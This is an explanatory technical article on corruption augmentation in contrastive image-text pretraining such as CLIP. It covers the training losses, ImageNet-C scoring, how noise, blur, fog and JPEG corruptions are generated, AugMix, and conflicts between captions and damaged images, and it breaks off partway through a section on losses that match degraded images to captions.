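# Corruption augmentation in contrastive image-text pretraining

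## Contrastive image-text training and how corruption robustness is measured

Contrastive image-text pretraining trains two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, on pictures and captions from the web. The best-known model trained this way is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP can sort photographs into categories without any labelled examples of them, and developers have built its image network into systems for search, object detection and image generation. It is much less accurate on damaged pictures. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a mid-sized CLIP model classifies about two in three images correctly, but only about one in nine under heavy random noise.

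One proposed remedy is corruption augmentation, which adds artificial noise, blur, compression or weather effects to the training images. Researchers hope the image network will then produce similar outputs for corrupted and clean versions of the same picture. Judging whether this works requires some understanding of the training objective and the test that nearly all researchers use to count errors.

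### The encoders and the loss

Each of the two networks is an encoder, and the vector it outputs is an embedding. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the dot product of an image embedding and a text embedding equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. For a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, $v_j$ the embedding of caption $j$, and $s_{ij} = u_i^\top v_j$ their similarity. The loss is

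$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of matching image $i$ to its own caption out of all $N$ captions in the batch. The second is the probability of matching caption $i$ to its own image. Using both directions makes the loss symmetric. The loss falls as true pairs move together and false pairs move apart. OpenAI trained with batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

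The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in similarity. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, with $1/\tau$ capped at 100. At that cap, a caption whose cosine similarity to the image is 0.02 higher than another's is about seven times as probable, since $e^{2} \approx 7.4$. A small change in an embedding can therefore change the prediction.

This formula has no term for image quality, so a sharp photograph of a dog and a blurred one get similar embeddings only to the extent that the web data contain both sharp and blurred dog photographs with similar captions.

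The main alternative is the pairwise sigmoid loss, which Google researchers introduced in 2023 with a model called SigLIP. It turns every image-caption combination in the batch into a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sig}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and training sets the scale $t$ and the offset $b$. Captions no longer share one probability distribution, but this loss has no term for corruption either. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP, SigLIP and a third model, Google's ALIGN, under corruptions chosen for six settings, from medical scans to driving. CLIP was the most robust overall and ALIGN the least, while SigLIP did well in some settings but was less consistent across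 them. The three models also differ in training data, and ALIGN uses a different type of encoder, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of the sigmoid loss.

### Zero-shot classification

To classify images with such a model, a user writes one sentence per class, typically "a photo of a [class]", and runs the sentences through the text encoder. This gives one unit-length vector $w_c$ for each class $c$. For a test image with embedding $u$, the model's answer is the class with the largest $u^\top w_c$, and the class probabilities have the same form as in training:

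$$p_c = \frac{e^{u^\top w_c/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{u^\top w_k/\tau}}$$

The procedure needs no labelled images, hence the name zero-shot.

The class vectors don't depend on the test image, so adding noise to the photograph moves only the image vector $u$. The predicted class changes when a different class vector becomes the closest to $u$. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, looked at images that CLIP misclassified under heavy frost and found that in a substantial fraction of them, the true class had only slightly lower similarity than the predicted class.

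Rewording the prompts does little to improve accuracy on corrupted images. In *Uniformity First*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) tested this on a ViT-B/16, a base-sized Vision Transformer that cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images was 23.06% with the plain prompt, 23.97% with an ensemble of 80 prompts, and 22.70% with prompts that named the corruption. An effective fix will probably have to act on the image encoder.

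### How little standard training alters the images

Augmentation means randomly altering training images so that the network trains on several versions of each one. OpenAI's team trained the original CLIP with almost no augmentation, only taking a random square crop from each resized image. OpenCLIP, the widely used open reimplementation, defaults to crops that keep 90 to 100% of the image area.

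Image-only self-supervised learning, which trains without captions, alters images much more heavily than CLIP does. SimCLR, which Google researchers published in 2020, makes two altered copies, or views, of each image, and its loss pulls their embeddings together. A crop may keep as little as 8% of the picture. SimCLR also flips half of the views, distorts the colours of 80%, turns 20% grey and blurs half. It makes such large changes because two gently cropped copies of a photograph share nearly the same mix of colours, and a network could match them on that alone without learning anything about objects. CLIP doesn't need these changes because it matches each image to a caption instead of a second view, and with 400 million pairs overfitting was a minor worry.

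Blur, brightness and contrast changes are thus routine in image-only pretraining but absent from contrastive image-text pretraining. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes Meta's image-only model of that name, offers weak evidence that these augmentations improve robustness. The model had the best result on corrupted ImageNet images in a comparison that included SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP. But the scores are not zero-shot, since they come from classifiers trained on labelled ImageNet data on top of frozen encoders, and the models differ in much besides augmentation.

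### ImageNet-C and its scores

The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by damaging the ImageNet validation images with 15 algorithms. They fall into four families:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a coloured salt-and-pepper effect.
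- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness.
- Digital: changes of contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity, so each image gets a different fog pattern, for example. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so images corrupted with noise are also slightly compressed.

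They also set a rule that networks should not be trained on the test corruptions, and that researchers who break the rule should say so. The benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles corruptions it was not trained on, and earlier experiments had found that training on one type of blur did not carry over to others. Corruption augmentation makes this harder to measure, because a good score is weaker evidence of robustness to other corruptions when the training corruptions are more like the 15 in the benchmark.

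A raw average over corruptions would mix hard ones with easy ones, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error and its mean over the 15 types, the mCE, are

$$\text{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE}^{f} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}^{f}_{c}$$

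Authors usually multiply by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. Suppose there were only two corruptions, with these invented error rates averaged over the severities:

| | Error under noise | Error under brightness change | Mean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 45% | 32.5% | 100 |
| Model A | 60% | 36% | 52.0% | 73.3 |
| Model B | 72% | 27% | 50.5% | 70.0 |

Model A's mCE is the average of 60/90 and 36/45, and model B's is the average of 72/90 and 27/45. A has the higher mean accuracy, but B has the better mCE because the reference model makes half as many errors under brightness change as under noise, so each percentage point of error under brightness change counts twice as much. Any reference model will do, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out, as do Koddenbrock and colleagues, but two mCE figures are comparable only if they use the same one.

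Neither number shows how far a model has fallen from its own clean accuracy. For that there is the relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The choice of score affected the conclusions from the start. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a much deeper network from 2015, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE did not improve. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks were better at recognising objects but no better at withstanding corruption.

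For CLIP, the choice of robustness measure can reverse a ranking. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, compared a ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet images with CLIP's ResNet-50. The supervised network's accuracy fell from 76.13% on clean images to 39.17% on corrupted ones, while CLIP's fell from 59.85% to 26.67%. The supervised network was more accurate on corrupted images and kept a larger share of its clean accuracy (51% against 45%), but CLIP lost fewer percentage points (33 against 37). A paper that reports only one of these measures can make either model look more robust, so it is safest to ask for both clean and corrupted accuracy.

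*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests vision-language models under 133 corruption settings that vary in type and severity. Averages can also hide the worst cases, so in addition to the average it reports the largest single drop in accuracy and the share of settings in which accuracy falls by more than a tenth of its value on clean images.

### What a corruption is not

Corruption is synthetic damage applied without regard to the model under test, and robustness to it is scored as an average over the corrupted images. In a natural distribution shift, the test images are undamaged but happen to be sketches, cartoons or odd viewpoints. An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker computes against a particular model, and robustness to it is scored by the worst case within a small limit on the size of the change. CLIP's scores on the three differ widely. The CLIP ViT-B/16 that Huang and colleagues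 tested scored 24.52% on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, but 46.12% on sketches and 73.99% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions. (ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, which makes it easier.) In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), a CLIP ViT-B/32 dropped from 76.7% to 4.0% on a group of general datasets when an attacker could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, which is too small to see.

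### How unmodified models score

The table gives zero-shot accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/16 at severity 5 alone, which Huang and colleagues measured in 2026, and averaged over all five severities, which Wang and colleagues measured in 2024.

| Family | Corruption | Severity 5 only | Mean of severities 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 11.20% | 39.48% |
| | Shot | 12.48% | 37.82% |
| | Impulse | 12.04% | 35.05% |
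| Blur | Defocus | 23.36% | 42.03% |
| | Glass | 15.16% | 33.22% |
| | Motion | 24.48% | 44.75% |
| | Zoom | 22.68% | 36.60% |
| Weather | Snow | 32.36% | 43.52% |
| | Frost | 29.82% | 42.72% |
| | Fog | 35.82% | 51.53% |
| | Brightness | 54.02% | 62.33% |
| Digital | Contrast | 17.30% | 47.92% |
| | Elastic | 12.76% | 41.27% |
| | Pixelation | 31.04% | 49.76% |
| | JPEG | 33.34% | 50.01% |
| **All 15** | | **24.52%** | **43.87%** |

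The severity-5 column is well replicated. In *BATCLIP*, Maharana, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured 24.51% accuracy for the same architecture on 5,000 images per corruption, compared with 67.7% on clean images. A model trained without OpenAI's private data has the same weakness. Adachi and colleagues used a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, an open collection of web images, and it scored 66.97% on clean images and 23.06% on ImageNet-C, with all three noise types between 6% and 8%.

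The two averages in the table differ by nearly 20 points, although both are nominally for the same model. Recent papers mostly quote severity 5 and older ones mostly quote the mean, so a reader who compares the two will see progress or decline that isn't there. The ranking of corruptions also changes. Contrast is among the worst in the left column but looks mild in the right. Its two figures together imply an average accuracy of roughly 56% over the first four severities, followed by a sharp drop at the fifth. This estimate is approximate because Wang and colleagues averaged 80 prompts and Huang and colleagues used one. Brightness change is the mildest corruption in both columns, but at severity 5 it still lowers accuracy by nearly 14 points from the clean figure of about 67.7%.

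It is less clear at what severity the loss begins. Maharana and colleagues saw a noticeable loss at severity 1 for most corruptions. In *SwordBench* (2026), which used selected concepts from ImageNet, Gaussian noise visibly hurt CLIP only from severity 3 and shot noise only from severity 4. The results may differ because a few easily recognised objects tolerate more noise than 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. *SwordBench* also omits severity 5 from its experiments because corruption that strong often hides the object. No encoder could avoid some of the errors in the left-hand column, so training should not be expected to bring 24.5% back up to 67.7%. But some of the loss does arise inside the encoder. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) showed that the embeddings of different images grow more alike as severity rises.

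Larger models are much more robust to corruption. In tests by Maharana and colleagues, ViT-L/14 reached 39.55% accuracy at severity 5, 15 points above the smaller ViT-B/16. The type of encoder also matters. In 2024 measurements by Wang and colleagues, CLIP's large convolutional network, ResNet50x16, was more accurate than ViT-B/16 on clean images (70.67% to 68.43%) but less accurate on corrupted ones (41.39% to 43.87%).

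From the same measurements, Wang and colleagues concluded that CLIP is less robust to synthetic corruption than classifiers trained on labelled ImageNet images. The accuracies on corrupted images support this, since a supervised ViT-B/16 averaged 60.12% over all corruptions and severities, some 16 points above CLIP. But the supervised model was also 16 points ahead on clean images, at 84.20%, and both models lost about 24 points under corruption. On this architecture, at least, CLIP was less accurate than its supervised counterpart but no more fragile.

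## How corrupted training images are made

A training program decodes each image file into pixel values, takes a random crop and resizes the crop to the encoder's input size (224 by 224 pixels for most CLIP models). It then normalises the colours by subtracting a fixed average from each colour channel and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. Corruption augmentation usually adds a step between resizing and normalising. The program draws new random numbers each time it loads an image, so the same photograph may be noisy on one pass, foggy on the next and undamaged on most others. The caption stays the same, so it may no longer match the image if it mentions weather or colour.

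### The operations

Let $x$ be a pixel value between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every value:

$$x' = \text{clip}(x + \sigma\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the strength, and clipping cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. Shot noise imitates a sensor that counts individual photons. If a fully bright pixel receives $\lambda$ photons on average, the program draws a random count $n$ and rescales it:

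$$x' = \text{clip}(n/\lambda), \qquad n \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda x)$$

Before clipping, shot noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{x/\lambda}$ at pixel value $x$, so it leaves black areas unchanged and alters bright areas most. Impulse noise sets a randomly chosen share of the values to 0 or 1.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, an operation called convolution:

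$$x'(p) = \sum_{q} k(q)\,x(p-q)$$

The kernel $k$ holds the weights, which add up to 1. A disc-shaped kernel gives defocus blur, a short line gives motion blur, and a bell-shaped kernel gives the Gaussian blur in SimCLR. In ImageNet-C, zoom blur instead averages several enlarged copies of the image, and frosted-glass blur shuffles nearby pixels.

JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds the strength $F$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step size $Q$:

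$$F' = Q \cdot \text{round}(F/Q)$$

A lower JPEG quality setting means larger rounding steps. Faint patterns round to zero, so fine detail disappears first and the edges of the blocks begin to show.

Weather effects are overlays. For fog, Hendrycks and Dietterich generate a cloudy texture $T$ with the diamond-square algorithm, which fills a grid by averaging neighbouring points and adding ever smaller random offsets. Their code blends it with the image, whose brightest value is $M$:

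$$x' = \text{clip}\!\left((x + tT)\,\frac{M}{M+t}\right)$$

With $M = 1$ and $t = 3$, the original image contributes a quarter of the result. Frost overlays photographs of ice crystals on the image, and snow adds random, streaked flakes to a whitened copy of it.

These are some of the settings in the ImageNet-C code:

| Corruption | Parameter | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | 0.08 | 0.38 |
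| Shot noise | Photons at full brightness $\lambda$ | 60 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | Share of values replaced | 3% | 27% |
| Defocus blur | Radius of the disc | 3 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Fog | Strength $t$ | 1.5 | 3 |
| Contrast | Multiplier on distance from the mean | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| JPEG | Quality setting | 25 | 7 |

The steps between severities are uneven. The contrast multiplier halves from 0.1 to 0.05 between severities 4 and 5, and at 0.05 an image that used all 256 brightness levels has about 13 left. That probably explains why CLIP performs fairly well on low-contrast images up to severity 4 but fails at severity 5.

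Anyone can reuse these scripts for training, but doing so breaks the benchmark's rule against training on its corruptions. The original scripts are written for a fixed image size, so the open-source library yamle includes an adapted copy that accepts any size.

### Why the order matters

Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, and averaging $n$ independent noise values divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose a program adds noise with $\sigma = 0.26$ (severity 4) to a photograph and then shrinks it to a quarter of its width and height. Each new pixel averages about 16 old ones, so the noise's standard deviation falls to about 0.065, which is milder than severity 1. A blur with a radius of eight pixels also shrinks to two. Because photographs and crops vary in size, corrupting before resizing also makes the severity vary unintentionally from image to image.

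Another error is to add noise after normalisation, which makes the noise weaker than intended. CLIP's normalisation divides by roughly 0.27, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at that stage equals only 0.027 on the original scale.

Compressing a noisy image can lower a classifier's accuracy, even when people can hardly see the difference. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the model correctly classified 57% of test images with noise added in memory, but only 10% of the published ImageNet-C files, which have the same kind of noise but were saved as lightly compressed JPEGs. Averaged over all five severity levels, noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 27 percentage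 points when the noise was added in memory, but by less than 4 on the files.

When someone takes a photograph, the lens blurs the image, then the sensor adds noise, and then the device compresses the image when it saves the file. Training on images with added noise, without compressing them afterwards, may therefore do little to prepare a model for noisy photographs from the web.

### Choosing the type, severity and probability

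For each image, the program decides at random whether to corrupt it and, if so, picks a corruption type and severity at random. OpenAI trained with batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. At that batch size, a 5% chance of corruption would give about 1,640 corrupted images per batch, or about 22 for each combination of type and severity if they were spread evenly over 15 types and five severities.

Severity can also vary continuously. Ford and colleagues drew $\sigma$ uniformly between 0 and 0.4 for each image, so mild noise was as common as heavy noise. The maximum severity must not destroy the image. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) enforce this limit in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*. Their method corrupts images by slightly changing the weights of a network that reproduces images, searching for the changes that most mislead the classifier. It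 then compares the corrupted image with the original using structural similarity, a score based on local brightness, contrast and structure, and weakens the corruption if the score is too low.

The probability of corrupting a training image can apparently be small. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur in varying proportions. Error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none of it. They suggest that networks can memorise rare training examples. If this carries over to CLIP, most of its training images can stay uncorrupted. But the experiment used CIFAR-10, a labelled set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and models trained on web captions may not behave the same way.

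### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, took a different approach and kept the benchmark's corruptions out of training altogether. AugMix builds varied images from simple edits such as rotating, shifting and posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels:

1. Make three copies of the image and apply to each a chain of one to three randomly chosen edits, with random strengths.
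2. Average the three results with random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1.
3. Blend that average with the original image, using another random weight $m$.

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

If the original image's share $m$ is 0.4 and the chain weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final image is 40% original, with 30%, 18% and 12% from the three chains. The chain weights are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution and $m$ from a Beta distribution. With the default settings, every combination is equally likely, so the original contributes half on average. Blending in the original limits how far the image drifts from a realistic photograph. A single long chain would also give variety, but it would quickly make the photograph unrealistic.

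To build AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues started from an existing list of image edits and removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out a square. They also left out noise and blur, because networks tend to memorise the specific distortions they train on. AugMix cut the average error on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10 from 28.4% to 12.4%, using an extra loss term that penalises different predictions for different copies of an image.

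### When training and test corruptions look alike

Gaussian data augmentation, the method in the Ford experiment, is much simpler, and its gains were uneven across corruptions. Ford and colleagues could run 12 of the 15 corruptions in memory. On the 11 other than Gaussian noise, training with noise raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6%. Most of that increase came from shot and impulse noise, which gained more than 28 points each. The remaining nine gained 3 points on average, but accuracy fell on two of them, from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast.

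Training on corrupted images doesn't eliminate the errors the corruption causes. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but 77.5% on new images with the same noise.

Later methods made the noise harder for the classifier to handle. In 2020, *A simple way to make neural networks robust* described training a second network to generate noise that misleads the classifier, while the classifier learns to withstand it. This method did better on ImageNet-C than ordinary noise augmentation, which was already a strong baseline.

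Even when training follows the benchmark's rule against using its 15 corruptions, it's unclear how much of a gain on the benchmark reflects general robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow uniform noise in training because it isn't one of the 15, but it looks very much like Gaussian noise, which is. When Hendrycks and colleagues compared AugMix with Patch Gaussian, a method that adds Gaussian noise to a random square of the image, they replaced the Gaussian noise with uniform noise.

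Mintun and colleagues set out to measure likeness directly. They describe an alteration $t$ by a vector $f(t)$: the average shift it causes in the features of a trained classifier. The distance between a training scheme and a test corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average vector to the nearest alteration $a$ in a large sample $A$ from the scheme:

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\right\rVert$$

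The distance is measured to the nearest alteration rather than the average one because, as in the mixing experiment, a few similar training images are enough. Across 512 training schemes built from nine simple edits, a smaller distance generally went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

Overlaying shifted copies of an image resembles motion blur, and classifiers trained on such overlays made fewer errors under motion blur even without any blur in training. AugMix also makes such overlays, so removing blur from its list of operations did not fully separate training from testing. Frosted-glass blur behaved more like noise than blur. This is consistent with the Ford results, where training on noise improved accuracy on frosted-glass blur by 13 points.

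Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards and concentric waves. They set the severities so that a normally trained ResNet-50 would make about as many errors on them as on ImageNet-C.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
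|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AutoAugment applies combinations of edits chosen by an automatic search, and DeepAugment passes images through networks with distorted weights. AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on unfamiliar corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. The unfamiliar corruptions are not simply harder, because several networks whose robustness comes from something other than augmentation showed no consistent decline on them.

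All of these experiments used classifiers trained on labelled images, mostly with older convolutional networks, so the percentages don't transfer to CLIP. A fair test of CLIP also needs corruptions that look different from the ones used in training.

### When a caption describes the damage

Calian and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that training on corrupted images leads to the right classifier given enough data, under two conditions. The training corruptions must cover every corruption that can occur later, and none of them may change the correct label. Mintun and colleagues studied cases where the first condition fails, and image-caption training can violate the second.

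Adding fog to a photograph of a dog doesn't change the label "dog", but it can make a caption wrong, because captions often describe more than the object. If the program adds fog to a photograph captioned "a clear morning at the harbour", the caption no longer matches the image, but the loss still pulls the image towards it. The loss also pushes the image away from the more than 32,000 other captions in the batch, one of which may describe the foggy version better.

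Corruption can also weaken the meaning of a word without making any caption false. Suppose that one image in 500 shows real fog and that all their captions mention it. (These numbers are invented.) If the program adds fog to 1% of the other images, the share of foggy-looking images whose caption mentions fog falls to

$$\frac{0.002}{0.002 + 0.01 \times 0.998} \approx 0.17$$

Before augmentation, every foggy image had a caption that mentioned fog. After augmentation, only one in six does, so representing fog helps the encoder less in matching images to captions. The harm is smaller if the encoder can tell artificial fog from real fog, but then training on artificial fog will also help less with real foggy photographs.

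The risk differs between corruptions. Captions often mention snow, darkness and colour, sometimes mention blur, and hardly ever mention sensor noise or compression. Training on noise may also help the most. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) tested a range of image alterations and found that noise moved CLIP's embeddings furthest, while flips and changes in brightness and contrast moved them least.

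In *UniCLIP*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence that altering images can spoil image-caption pairs. They trained on about 2.9 million pairs, made three views of each image, and matched the views to the caption and to one another. In half of the experiments, they also gave the model 11 numbers describing each view's crop, colour changes, amount of blur, and whether it was flipped or turned grey. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on clean ImageNet images.

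| Views of each image | Without the description | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| Three mild | 24.49% | 23.40% |
| One mild, two strong | 24.76% | 27.84% |
| Three strong | 22.60% | 26.43% |

Without the description, replacing three mild views with three strong ones lowered the score by nearly 2 points. Both kinds of view had colour changes 80% of the time and blur half of the time, and the strong ones added tighter crops, flips and greyscale. The experiment therefore shows that some alterations do harm, but it didn't isolate the effect of blur or test noise, fog or compression.

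The description goes only to the projection head, the small network that turns the image encoder's output into the final embedding. The encoder has to process the altered image without it, while the head can use it to correct for the mismatch with the caption. When Lee and colleagues gave the description to the encoder instead, accuracy fell from 27.84% to 23.25%. In one illustration, they shifted the colour of yellow flowers to orange. The model gave a caption about orange flowers the higher score without the description, but favoured the original caption about yellow flowers with it. The correction requires knowing how the image was altered, so at test time it can't help with a photograph damaged before it reached the model.

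A simpler precaution is to corrupt few images or keep an undamaged view of each. The table gives this some support, since including one mild view removed the loss even without the description. *Captured by Captions* (2025) adds a possible reason. It reports that captions that fit their images poorly can make CLIP memorise more, but suggests the effect weakens when training doesn't repeat each mismatched pair very often. Applying new random damage on every pass has the same advantage. None of these experiments varied the probability of corruption, so there is no measured safe level.

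Developers can also leave out the operations most likely to make an image contradict its caption. Lee and colleagues point out that CLIP and SLIP, a variant that adds an image-only loss, avoid severe mismatches by only cropping the images that are matched to captions. They did not measure how much leaving out only colour changes would improve accuracy.

Heavily altered images don't always hurt training. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) compared CLIP models trained with SimCLR's strong alterations and with CLIP's usual mild ones. The models trained with mild alterations did about 10% worse when transferred to other tasks. Strong alterations include greyscale and colour distortion, which can make an image contradict its caption, so the harm from these conflicts must have been smaller than the benefit of variety. The models were trained on COCO, a small collection of captioned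 photographs, where overfitting is a greater danger than with the 400 million pairs used to train the original CLIP.

The remaining option is to edit the caption. A program that adds fog to an image could also add "in fog" to the text, which would keep the caption accurate. But this would also teach the encoder to place a foggy bridge near "a bridge in fog" and away from "a bridge", whereas corruption augmentation is meant to keep the foggy and clear images close together. Lee and colleagues used edited captions only to probe their finished model, as with the flowers.

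### Separating content from style

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *CLAP*, offer a theoretical argument for editing text. They assume that two sets of hidden causes produce every image $x$ and text $t$: content $c$, such as the kind of object, and style $s$, such as colour or artistic technique. The class label $y$ depends on content alone:

$$x = g_x(c, s), \qquad t = g_t(c, s), \qquad y = g_y(c)$$

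An augmentation changes the style $s$ and leaves the content $c$ unchanged. If a network learns to give the original and altered versions similar embeddings, while keeping different examples apart, it should retain content and discard style. But the theory requires every style factor to change, which is hard to do with image operations. For example, no standard augmentation turns a photograph of a dog into a sketch of the same dog, whereas in a caption this only requires replacing the word "photograph" with "sketch".

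CLAP leaves CLIP's encoders frozen and trains a small extra network on prompts such as "a realistic painting of a large red car". It randomly deletes the size, colour, image type or art style from a prompt, or changes the word order, and trains the network to give the original and altered prompts similar embeddings. CLAP then adds the trained network on top of both the text and image encoders, assuming that text and images share the same hidden causes.

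Cai and colleagues compared CLAP with an image version trained on crops and colour distortions of synthetic pictures. With the prompt "a photo of a [class]", average zero-shot accuracy over four datasets was 79.7% for plain CLIP, 77.4% for the image version and 80.6% for CLAP. The image version did slightly better than plain CLIP on the two datasets with the fewest classes and worse on the other two, by 6 points on the largest. These results support the claim that ordinary image augmentation separates style from content poorly, at least with a small network on a frozen encoder.

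But what counts as style depends on the task. Colour doesn't matter for recognising a car, but it does for finding a red one. Fog is a nuisance in object recognition, but a caption about the weather may describe it. CLAP avoids this problem by assuming a class label that depends only on content, but free-form captions have no such label. Its robustness tests covered reworded prompts, noise added to the prompts' embeddings and adversarial attacks, so it is still unknown whether CLAP helps with noisy, blurred or foggy images.

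## Losses that tie a degraded image to its clean original

The encoder's output for a damaged training image can be trained to match either the caption, as in ordinary training, or the clean original. Using the clean original avoids relying on a vague or mistaken caption, but the encoder can then also match the two images by discarding information from both.

Let $\tilde u_i$ be the embedding of the degraded copy of image $i$, with $u_i$ and $v_j$ standing for clean images and captions as before. The degraded copy's probabilities over the captions in a batch have the same form as in the CLIP loss:

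$$\tilde p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\tilde u_i^\top v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\tilde u_i^\top v_k/\tau}}$$

The clean image's probabilities, $p_{ij}$, use $u_i$ instead.

An invented example with three captions and a temperature $\tau$ of 0.01 makes the losses easier to compare:

| Caption | Clean similarity | Clean probability | Degraded similarity | Degraded probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image's own | 0.30 | 99.33% | 0.26 | 72.97% |
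| A second | 0.25 | 0.67% | 0.25 | 26.85% |
| A third | 0.20 | 0.005% | 0.20 | 0.18% |

Degrading the image lowers its similarity to the correct caption by 0.04 and leaves its similarity to the other two captions unchanged, but the correct caption loses more than a quarter of its probability.

### Matching the degraded image to its caption

The simplest choice is to treat the degraded copy as one more training image:

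$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}} = -\log \tilde p_{ii}$$

This is the image-to-caption half of the CLIP loss. (The other half depends on the other images in the batch, so the example leaves it out.) The loss is 0.315 for the degraded image and 0.007 for the clean one. Its gradient with respect to the degraded embedding is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}}{\partial \tilde u_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\sum_j \tilde p_{ij}\, v_j - v_i\right)$$

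Training moves the embedding in the opposite direction, towards its own caption and away from the others in proportion to their probabilities. In the example, the pull towards the correct caption is (1 − 0.7297)/0.01, or about 27, for the degraded image and 0.67 for the clean one. Because the pull is about 40 times as strong for the degraded image, a small share of such images can have a large effect on training. The gradient also updates the text encoder, moving the caption's embedding towards that of the degraded image.

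This loss does not compare the degraded image with the clean one. Two image embeddings that each have a similarity of 0.30 to the same caption, an angle of about 73 degrees, can have any similarity to each other from −0.82 to 1. The pull towards the correct caption also weakens once that caption is slightly ahead, since a lead of 0.05 already gives it 99% of the probability in the example. If the degradation has made the caption wrong, the loss still pulls the image towards it.

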